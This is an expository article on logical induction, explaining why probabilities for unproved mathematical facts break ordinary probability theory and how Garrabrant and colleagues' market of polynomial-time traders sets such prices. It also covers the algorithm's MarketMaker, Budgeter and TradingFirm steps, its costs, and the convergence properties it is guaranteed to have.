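# Logical induction and the indexing problem for agents that reason about their own decisions

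## Why a reasoner needs probabilities for mathematical facts

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) and proved that a computer program can carry it out. The method belongs to the study of reasoning with limited computing power, where logic and probability theory overlap. It also bears on decision theory, because an agent that runs as a computer program can treat its own choice as a mathematical statement, namely that this program produces a particular output, and estimate the statement's probability.

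A reasoner may want probabilities for mathematical facts that it cannot compute. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the example of digit number 10^100 of pi, which nobody has the computing power to find. A sensible person gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random and any statement about it is already true or false. Someone who was nearly sure of a 9 without having done a calculation would need to justify that confidence. The 1/10 is based on the digits computed so far, among which no value stands out, and on the lack of any known shortcut to the remote ones. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi.

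Uncertainty about mathematical facts differs from uncertainty about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer that takes an input and runs a program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and we can remove it only by looking at the coin. We may also know the input but still be unsure of the output, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and we have not worked that out. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth mathematics already settles. We can reduce it just by thinking, without observing anything new.

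Such thinking can change a probability gradually. Yuan's example is a very large number N, whose chance of being prime, before any tests, is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. If the last digit is odd and not a 5, the chance rises to about 1 in 92. If the number is also not divisible by 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 61. Mathematicians reason about open conjectures in a similar but looser way. David Corfield, a philosopher commenting on Yuan's essay, quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it and gave evidence for the broader one. Most of them then came to believe both, although Thurston had proved nothing that bore directly on Poincaré's statement.

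### Why ordinary probability theory rules this out

The 1/10 violates a rule that links probability to logic. If A implies B, then P(A) must be at most P(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.

Let A be the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, and let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a long but finite calculation proves φ from the axioms of arithmetic. Given those axioms, A therefore implies φ, so P(A) ≤ P(φ). Since P(A) is 1, P(φ) is also 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "not φ" probability 1, so P(φ) is 0. So the reasoner cannot assign φ a probability of 1/10. It must assign the correct value, 1 or 0, even if it has not done the calculation.

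The argument works for every theorem, however long its proof. Ordinary probability theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, the idealization that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. Yuan reaches the same conclusion from a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. Any assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual rules amounts to a distribution over the models of a theory, which are the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Theorems are true in every model, so they get probability 1, and the reasoner can be uncertain only about statements that the axioms do not decide. For instance, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, does not prove its own consistency, so an omniscient reasoner may be unsure whether it is consistent but certain of every digit of pi.

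Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, does not help here. A reasoner revises its beliefs only when it learns something to which it had given a probability below 1. An omniscient reasoner already gives every provable statement probability 1, so it would learn nothing from a new proof. Human mathematicians and actual computers, however, ordinarily learn by finding proofs.

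### The Dutch book argument

Rules with such an awkward consequence need a good defence, and the best-known one concerns betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, treated a person's probabilities as the prices at which he would buy or sell bets. They argued that someone who breaks the rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a man gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. He then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so he loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

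The same argument applies to pi. The reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 buys the ticket and collects $1. If he found another digit, he sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can win in much the same way, but his win is not a Dutch book because the coin could have landed on its other side. Since the digit could not have been different, the reasoner's loss on φ was certain from the start, and offering the price was irrational by the standard of the Dutch book argument.

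The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that a reasoner must be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues take up this complaint. The Dutch book argument proves too much, because it puts people who have not finished a calculation in the same class as people whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than 1.

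A reasoner that never gambles still needs these probabilities, because decisions use probabilities in the same way as bets do. Under the standard rule, expected utility, a decision maker multiplies the value (the utility) of each possible outcome of an action by its probability given that action, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest total. If a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 when digit number 10^100 is a 7, a person who gives that digit a 1/10 chance of being a 7 and values money in proportion to its amount expects to lose $1 by buying the ticket, and so declines. An omniscient reasoner would know whether buying the ticket gains $8 or loses $2, but someone who doesn't know the digit can't calculate the ticket's value that way.

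### Attempts to do without omniscience

The statistician I. J. Good had already raised this problem with an example much like Yuan's. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considered the proposition that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He found it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to give it a probability of about 1/10, but admitted that under his own theory, and most others, he had to reject that judgment. He thought the problem mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by treating a statement as true merely because it seems very likely.

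To remedy this, Good changed one axiom. In his original theory, equivalent propositions had to have equal probabilities. In the revised version, they must have equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 only once its reader has proved it. A person's beliefs can therefore be reasonable on Monday and unreasonable on Tuesday because he spent Monday evening on a proof, even though he has learned nothing new about the outside world. Good accepted this, and remarked that when beliefs turn out to conflict, one should call them *now* unreasonable. But the new axiom constrains beliefs very little before the proof is found. For example, it allows a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10 for a claim about the millionth figure.

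In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking similarly revised the Dutch book argument by letting possibility depend on the person. Roughly, an outcome counts as possible for someone who cannot yet rule it out. The reasoner then can't be certain that the bookmaker will profit on φ, so the argument no longer shows that the reasoner is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach close to Hacking's in spirit but find his methods unsatisfactory. The reasoner still needs a way to decide how likely each outcome is when it can't rule that outcome out.

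Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) starts instead by defining an ideal distribution over whole mathematical theories, and shows that a computer can approximate it. Jeremy Hahn sets out the method in notes from a workshop on the subject. The procedure repeatedly draws a sentence at random, with weight 2 to the power of minus its length, so that each extra symbol halves the chance. It skips any sentence that contradicts the ones already chosen or follows from them. The probability of a statement is the chance that the chosen sentences eventually imply it. No program can decide in general whether one sentence follows from others, so no computer can run this procedure exactly, but one can make provisional choices and withdraw them when it finds a contradiction.

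An approximation of this kind gets closer to the ideal distribution the longer it runs, but that leaves its probabilities at any given moment largely unconstrained. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program and two claims, that its output on input 7 is 0 and that its output on input 7 is 1. A reasoner could give both claims probability 1 until the program halts, then correct itself, and still approach the right answer in the limit. The ideal distribution doesn't help with the remote digits of pi either. Once it includes the axioms of arithmetic, it gives every claim about those digits a probability of 0 or 1, while the 1/10 we wanted applies only before the digit has been calculated.

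Updating a prior on each new proof also has a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so a reasoner that runs on a real machine must begin with inconsistent beliefs. If it conditions those beliefs on one proved statement after another, they fluctuate widely instead of converging.

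Paul Christiano proposed another scheme in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues group it with the proposals of Hacking and Demski because all three require P(A) to be at most P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Mathematicians usually suspect a connection long before they can prove it. None of the three schemes specifies how much such a suspicion should change their probabilities, though a theory of logical uncertainty ought to.

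Logical induction keeps the betting argument but limits the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can produce efficiently. A reasoner fails the test only if such a bookmaker can make unlimited gains while risking a limited sum. The reasoner can therefore lose 90 cents on one laboriously computed digit and still pass, but it would fail if the bookmaker had a method for winning on digit after digit. Avoiding that failure pushes its probabilities for remote digits towards 1/10. The formal version treats probabilities as prices in a market where these bookmakers trade.

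### An agent's own choice as a mathematical fact

The value of pi doesn't depend on who is reasoning about it, but when a reasoner has to act, some of its logical uncertainty is about itself. Demski and Garrabrant explain how with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching a screen, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head as a function from button presses to pictures. In principle, he can choose well simply by trying each input in that function and picking the one with the best result.

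Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to improve, and is smaller than that world. She cannot store a complete model of it, least of all one that includes a complete model of herself, so she cannot be logically omniscient. She also has no function that takes her action as an input. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, and she will take only one action.

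If Emmy is a deterministic program, her choice is a mathematical fact. Call the program A, and suppose it must choose between a left door and a right door. Its code is finite and each step of its run determines the next, so someone with enough paper could follow the run by hand and find that, say, A outputs left. Arithmetic can describe every step of this working, so the working amounts to a proof in Peano arithmetic. "A outputs left" is therefore a theorem, and "A outputs right" is refutable, even before anyone runs the program. Both have the same standing as statements about the 87,653rd digit of pi.

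Most agents also take in observations, which correspond to the input wire in the earlier example. Emmy may be empirically uncertain about which door has a light above it, but her program's response to each possible observation is fixed. A coin toss inside the program counts as another input. The theorem describes what the program computes. Whether Emmy then walks through the left door is an empirical matter, because hardware can fail.

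As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a perfect Bayesian that knows its own source code would also know its own action. It would assign probability 1 to "A outputs left" before comparing the two doors, but to calculate expected utility it must estimate how things would go behind each one. Without omniscience, Emmy can assign probability 0.5 to each output while she deliberates. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this does not fully solve the problem, since an agent with limited powers may still come to predict its own action. Emmy's deliberation is also a computation, and her probability for "A outputs left" can change at every stage of it.

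Emmy wants to know what follows if she takes a certain action now, but each of her probabilities is for a particular sentence at a particular stage of computation. The indexing problem is the difficulty of determining which sentence, stage, condition and earlier cases her question refers to.

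## How a market of traders sets the probabilities

Logical induction proceeds in numbered days. On day n, a reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, and it may revise all of them the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet separates the beliefs a reasoner already has from those it could reach with more computing. For example, most people know immediately that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long string of ones adds up to an even number.

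The numbers in the spreadsheet are the market's prices, and the bookmakers who bet against the reasoner are programs called traders.

### Proofs, prices and worlds

The deductive process, a program that produces a growing list of proved sentences, settles the bets. The list on day n, called D_n, is finite, and the process never removes a sentence from it. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters. Another example is a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner can read the list, but it should also give high prices to sentences that will appear there only much later.

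The price of a sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If P_n(φ) is 0.75, the reasoner must sell shares of φ for 75 cents that day to any trader that orders them and buy them at the same price from any trader that offers them. A trader may sell shares it doesn't own, in which case it receives the price at once and owes $1 per share if φ is true.

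Many shares pay out only after a very long time, and some never do because Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes their sentences. To judge a trader's performance in the meantime, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every world that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and the other logical connectives.

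This test is shallow because it checks only the logical connectives, such as "not" and "and". Let EVEN be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and let ODD be the sentence that it is odd. No plausible world makes both EVEN and "not EVEN" true. But a world in which EVEN and ODD are both true stays plausible until the deductive process lists something that excludes it, such as "not both EVEN and ODD". The advantage of the test is that a computer can carry it out, unlike a test of consistency with arithmetic. For a finite set of sentences, the computer can try every combination of truth values and check which ones respect the connectives.

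### What a trader may do

A trader is a program that takes the day's number, n, and produces a trading strategy. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy has a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at that day's prices, with a negative number meaning a sale. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about sums of primes, costs 98 cents. A trader that bets on simple arithmetic and against overpriced conjectures might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture. It would pay $3.60 and receive $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47.

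The formulas may use the price of any sentence on that day or an earlier one. They combine these prices with ordinary fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. For instance, if the price of φ on day 6 is 0.5 and the price of ψ on day 7 is 0.2, the formula max(0, P_6(φ) − P_7(ψ)) gives an order for 0.3 shares. If the price of ψ is higher than that of φ, the order is for zero shares.

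A trader can profit from such comparisons even if nothing in its code bears on whether φ is true. Suppose a share of φ costs $0.50 and a share of "not φ" costs $0.40, so buying one of each costs $0.90. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair always pays $1 and the trader gains $0.10. This is arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices. The bookmaker in the rain example did the reverse by selling an overpriced pair.

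The same purchase of EVEN at 0.5 and ODD at 0.4 is riskier. Until the deductive process has listed "EVEN or ODD", some plausible worlds make both sentences false, and the trader loses its 90 cents in those worlds. Once "EVEN or ODD" is listed, the pair pays at least $1 in every plausible world.

The simplest form of this arbitrage isn't allowed, because the number of shares a trader orders must be a continuous function of the prices, which means that it can't jump when a price changes by a tiny amount. The rule "buy one pair whenever the prices of φ and 'not φ' add up to less than 1" breaks this restriction, since the order drops from one pair to none when the sum reaches 1. When the sum is below 1, a trader can instead buy a fraction of a pair equal to the shortfall. At prices of 0.5 and 0.4, it buys a tenth of a pair for 9 cents and gains 1 cent, which is less than the 10 cents it would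 gain on a whole pair but equally safe.

The restriction is necessary because the reasoner will choose its prices by looking at the traders' strategies, while the traders' orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem this circularity could cause with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing self-referring sentences makes χ an ordinary arithmetical claim about the output of the pricing program. A trader could buy a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents, in which case the share will pay $1, and sell one otherwise, in which case the share will pay nothing. This trader profits at every price, so the reasoner has no good price to set.

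A continuous strategy can't do this. If it buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51, somewhere in between it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues also interpret the restriction as a limit on precision, since a continuous trader can't react fully to arbitrarily small differences in price.

Traders must also be efficient, which means that each must produce its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n. A limit of n^3 steps, for example, allows a thousand steps on day 10 and a million on day 100. Without such a limit, a trader could get around the continuity rule. The prices come from a program, so a trader with enough time could run that program to find the price of χ before placing its order. It would then buy or sell exactly one share, whatever the prices in its formula. A constant order is continuous, and this one would gain at least 50 cents once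 the deductive process settled χ. By doing this again with a new sentence each time an old one was settled, the trader could increase its gains without limit while never risking more than 50 cents.

Therefore, no computable market can withstand every computable trader. By the same argument, if a market withstands every polynomial-time trader, its prices can't be computed in polynomial time, because one of those traders could then compute them too.

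The choice of polynomial time is otherwise a matter of convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that it is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n^2 steps, would give a market that takes less computation to run but misses more patterns.

### Exploitation and the logical induction criterion

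A trader's net worth on day n is the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid so far, plus the value of its shares in some world that is plausible that day. Different worlds can give different values. The trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited gains at a limited risk, which means exactly that these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

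If φ stays at 0.5 and "not φ" at 0.4, the trader that buys a tenth of a pair each day gains 1 cent a day in every plausible world. It has gained $1 after 100 days and $100 after 10,000, and it never loses anything, so it exploits the market. If the reasoner corrects the two prices after a week, the trader's gain stops at 7 cents. This mistake does not make the market exploitable, because mistakes on a finite number of days can cost it only a finite sum.

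A trader can also exploit a market by taking a risk and waiting. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process lists the equation on some day t, the equation is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it paid. From day t on, those worlds are no longer plausible, and every share the trader has bought or will buy brings a gain of 50 cents. The trader's worst possible loss was about 50 cents times t, while its gain grows by 50 cents every day.

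A trader can exploit the market even if its shares never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, so the deductive process never settles either sentence. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in each plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering such prices, the trader can exploit it by buying more.

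A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. They show that the criterion leads to many forms of good reasoning about mathematics, such as recognizing patterns among theorems before the deductive process proves them. They also give a program that computes a logical inductor's prices for any deductive process, using three subroutines called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

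### Finding prices for one trader

MarketMaker handles a single trader. It takes the trader's strategy for day n and the prices from earlier days, then sets prices at which that day's order can gain at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10. Over infinitely many days, these limits add up to $1.

We can find the price by hand when a trader bets on only one sentence. Suppose the trader buys one share of φ at any price up to 0.4 and sells one at any price of 0.6 or above. Between those prices, its order falls linearly, with 5 − 10p shares ordered at price p.

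| Price of φ | Shares ordered | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | +1 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 0.45 | +0.5 | +$0.275 | −$0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.5 | −$0.225 | +$0.275 |
| 0.60 | −1 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |

At every price except 0.5, the trader gains if its bet is correct. At 0.5 it places no order, so it gains nothing in any world, and MarketMaker can set that price.

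If a trader orders one share of φ regardless of the price, MarketMaker raises the price to 1. The trader then pays $1 for a share that can never pay more than $1, so again it cannot profit. If a trader always sells, MarketMaker lowers the price to 0, and the trader receives nothing for its shares.

To prove that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to the current price and cuts off the result at 0 or 1. They concede that adding shares to dollars is odd, but the rule works for the proof. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the trader orders nothing, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0, and the proof covers all three cases.

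When the strategy covers m sentences, a set of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the adjustment rule maps each point in the cube to a point in the cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous function from such a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trading strategy is, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged, and at those prices the trader can't gain in any world.

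Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the point, and repeating the adjustment may not find it either. If the price in the example starts at 0.45, the trader orders half a share, which moves the price to 0.95. The trader then sells a share, and the price drops to 0. Next it buys a share, and the price rises to 1. From then on the price alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches 0.5.

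MarketMaker instead searches by brute force, trying every possible list of fractional prices in turn. For each list, it calculates the trader's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and it stops at the first list that keeps the gain within the limit. The limit includes a small allowance of 2^(-n) because the exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which fractions can only approximate. Since the strategy is continuous, fractions close enough to the fixed point always keep the gain within this allowance.

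In the example, the limit on day 5 is about 3.1 cents, and any price between roughly 0.494 and 0.506 passes. At 0.505 the trader sells a twentieth of a share and gains about 2.5 cents if φ is false. The same price fails on day 10, when the limit is below a tenth of a cent.

This way of choosing a probability is older than logical induction. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that a precursor is defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published in 2005. In their method, a forecaster gives a probability for one event at a time, such as rain tomorrow. Before each forecast, a gambler announces how much he will bet at each probability the forecaster might name. If his bet is a continuous function of that probability, the forecaster can always find a value at which the gambler bets nothing, or else a forecast of 0 or 1 at which his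 bet can't win. The hand calculation for φ is an instance of this. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to all the sentences of a formal language, where a bet may remain unsettled indefinitely. They acknowledge the influence of Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a betting market as a learning algorithm in 2012.

### Limiting each trader's losses

MarketMaker never uses the deductive process, so on its own it would set very bad probabilities. A trader that always buys "1 + 1 = 3" would keep that sentence's price at 1 forever. The reasoner therefore has to accept trades from many traders and stop accepting them from those that lose money.

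MarketMaker can handle only one strategy a day, so the program must first merge all the traders' orders into a single strategy. Simply adding the orders would not be safe, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. If one trader gains $1 a day by exploiting the market and another loses $1 a day, their combined worth never changes. MarketMaker could then keep the combined trader from profiting even though the market failed the criterion.

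Budgeter solves this by capping each trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could lose more than what remains of the budget. Suppose the budget is $3 and the trader has already lost $2 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size, which limits the loss to the remaining $1. If the trader's full-size orders would have lost a total of $3 or more by some earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter cancels all its further orders.

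These are possible losses, counted in the worst plausible world, so a trader may run out of money before the deductive process has settled its bets, even if those bets were right. When a sentence appears on the list, the worlds in which it is false no longer count, and a trader's position can improve. But Budgeter still excludes any trader that has already used up its budget.

A budget has no effect on a trader that never comes close to it. Traders that exploit the market have limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget doesn't change their trades. For example, if such a trader can never lose more than $4.50, it places the same orders with a budget of $5 and exploits the market just as well.

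### Combining all the traders

To merge the traders, TradingFirm needs a list that contains every efficient one. It makes this list by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit. To get a trader's strategy for day n, it runs the program on n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time with a valid strategy, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader orders nothing that day. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and no others. The time limits are necessary because no program can determine in general which other programs will eventually produce an answer.

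On day n, TradingFirm uses only the first n traders on the list. It cannot calculate which budget would suit each trader, so it makes a copy of each one for every whole-dollar budget ($1, $2, and so on). It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(-k-b), so the order from the third trader's $2 copy is multiplied by 1/32. The weights for all traders and budgets add up to 1.

Although every trader has infinitely many copies, the calculation is finite. TradingFirm can compute an upper limit on what a trader could have lost by day n. Copies with budgets above that limit all place the same order, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

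The weights also limit the combined trader's losses. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and its weight reduces this to b × 2^(-k-b). These maximum losses sum to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the combined trader can never be more than $2 down in a plausible world.

On each day n of the full algorithm, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to compute one combined strategy, which is a function of day n's prices. MarketMaker then finds prices at which that strategy can gain at most 2^(-n) dollars, and these become P_n. Only the finitely many sentences that appear in the combined strategy can have a price above 0, so the reasoner can write out each day's beliefs in full.

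Garrabrant and colleagues see an advantage in using traders where similar methods use forecasters. Many learning algorithms take a weighted average of predictions from a range of simple models and shift weight towards the models that do well. A trader, by contrast, doesn't need a complete set of predictions. The trader that compares φ with "not φ" contributes only a single piece of logic. The market as a whole also needs little information. If the sentences had only code numbers, the deductive process might report just that 8517 is false and that either 92305 or 19666 is true. The market would still learn to price claims about arithmetic from such reports.

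### Why no efficient trader can win

Suppose that some efficient trader exploits these prices. It has a position k on the list, and some budget b is large enough never to restrict it. TradingFirm leaves out the trader's trades from before day k, but these cover only finitely many days, so omitting them changes the trader's worth by at most a fixed amount. The copy with budget b therefore also gains without limit.

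If this copy gains G dollars in some plausible world, it adds 2^(-k-b) × G dollars to the combined trader's worth, and all the other copies together subtract at most $2. Since G can be arbitrarily large, the combined trader's worth could be too. But MarketMaker limits the combined trader's gains to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which is less than $1 in all. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

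The argument also limits how much a trader can gain. Since 2^(-k-b) × G − 2 must be less than 1, G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader is tenth on the list and never needs a budget above $5, it gains less than $98,304 after it enters. A trader may still make a large profit against a logical inductor, as long as its profits eventually stop.

### The order of the traders

How TradingFirm arranges its list affects the prices but not the proof. Let A be the trader from the table, whose order for φ falls from +1 to −1, and let B be a trader that orders one share of φ at any price. Suppose neither trades before day 10, no other trader trades at all, and the deductive process has not settled φ.

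If A is first on the list and B is second, A's copies have a total weight of 1/2 across all budgets and B's have 1/4. At a price of 0.55, A sells half a share, which counts as a quarter after weighting, and B buys one share, which also counts as a quarter. The two orders cancel, so the price is 0.55, within the small allowance.

With B first and A second, B's order counts as half a share, while A can sell at most a quarter of a share after weighting. The two trades can't balance at any price below 1, so MarketMaker sets the price at or very near 1. The same two traders can produce a price of 0.55 or about 1, depending only on which comes first.

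The difference doesn't last. The copy of B with a $1 budget paid $1 for its share, so it has lost everything in the worlds where φ is false, and it stops trading. On day 11, B's remaining weight is 1/4, the same as A's, and any price from 0.6 upwards balances their orders. As B's possible losses grow, more of its copies stop. Still, a trader with enough money left can keep a price wrong for a while, which can spoil a decision that depends on that price.

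Any computable ordering produces a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't recommend a particular one, so the price of a sentence on a given day depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The order in which MarketMaker searches the fractions is also arbitrary. On day 5 in the example, it could stop at 0.5 or at 0.505. These choices matter most early on, when a few traders have most of the weight and the allowance is large.

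### What the method costs

Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm is not for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". MarketMaker has to check each list of prices against every combination of truth values. Each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations, so thirty sentences have more than a billion. There is also no useful limit on how many lists the search must try. The paper doesn't state a running time, because the time depends heavily on the order of the traders and the fractions.

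There is also no good bound on how quickly the prices improve. The trader described earlier, which buys a tenth of a pair when the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 0.9, never loses, so all its budgeted copies trade alike. If it is tenth on the list, the copies have a total weight of 2^(-10), and by the argument above it can gain at most 3 × 2^10 dollars, or $3,072. It gains a cent a day while the ten-cent gap remains, so the bound allows the gap to last up to 307,200 days. If the trader were twentieth, the limit would be about 315 million days. Other traders could close the gap much sooner by placing larger orders, but how soon depends on where they come on the list.

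Better design could presumably improve these figures, but no design can provide a general deadline. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which P_n(φ) stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is still too low after a deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, a logical inductor's price for it stays below 1 by some margin in the long run, so we eventually find a missed deadline. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

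The algorithm also allocates computation without regard to which sentences people want answers about. A person who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to work on that sentence and others relevant to it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that it also isn't easy to see how the algorithm updates its beliefs. A price moves because many small programs have changed their orders or run out of money, and the market doesn't record the reasons.

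Garrabrant and colleagues defend the method as an ideal to learn from, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor uses every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run it, but statisticians and engineers use the same idea of weighting many models in methods that work well. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a practical version of their method might also be possible, using a narrow field of mathematics, a limited set of very fast traders and an approximate way of finding prices. They leave it to experiment whether such a system would learn to follow the rules of logic.

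## What logical inductors are guaranteed to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues' shorter paper lists twelve qualities that a good reasoner about mathematics should have, such as good calibration and knowledge of its own beliefs. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a computer can calculate the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit those prices. The other ten follow from these two.

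Each proof shows that if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could exploit the defect, and the market would fail the criterion. The theorems therefore apply to every logical inductor, however it computes its prices. The versions below concern a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Where prices settle

The price of every sentence eventually settles. In symbols, the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ) and so on approach a limit, written P_∞(φ).

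Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high price and start again. To respect the continuity rule, it begins buying at 45 cents and owns a full share by 40, then begins selling at 55 cents and finishes by 60. Each cycle brings in at least 10 cents in cash, whether or not φ is true. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought ten shares in the first cycle, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third, it would profit on each batch, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not exploit the market.

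The limiting prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability. P_∞ is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. If arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). By Gaifman's theorem, these properties make P_∞ a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with arithmetic.

The price of a theorem can't settle below $1, because a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could also exploit the market if φ settled at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. Each day, the trader would sell the first two for 70 cents and buy the third for 60. Once "not both φ and ψ" is on the list, the shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day. The day to start trading can be written into the trader's code. Nobody has to know which day that is,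 because the proof only requires that such a trader exists.

If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. Suppose the price sank towards 0 instead. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, and in that world each share is worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market even if none of its shares ever paid out. A similar trader, which sells as the price rises towards 1, rules out a limit of 1.

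A stronger version of the theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent with the theory the market already uses, a logical inductor's limiting price for the first n axioms together stays above the same positive number for every n. If the market instead priced the axioms like independent coin tosses, that price would halve with each new axiom and tend to 0.

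An author known as Diffractor proved that a market that used the limiting prices every day would not be a logical inductor, even though those prices look like the best beliefs a reasoner could have. No program can compute the limiting prices, because they agree with all the consequences of arithmetic. Even if someone could supply them, an efficient trader could exploit them.

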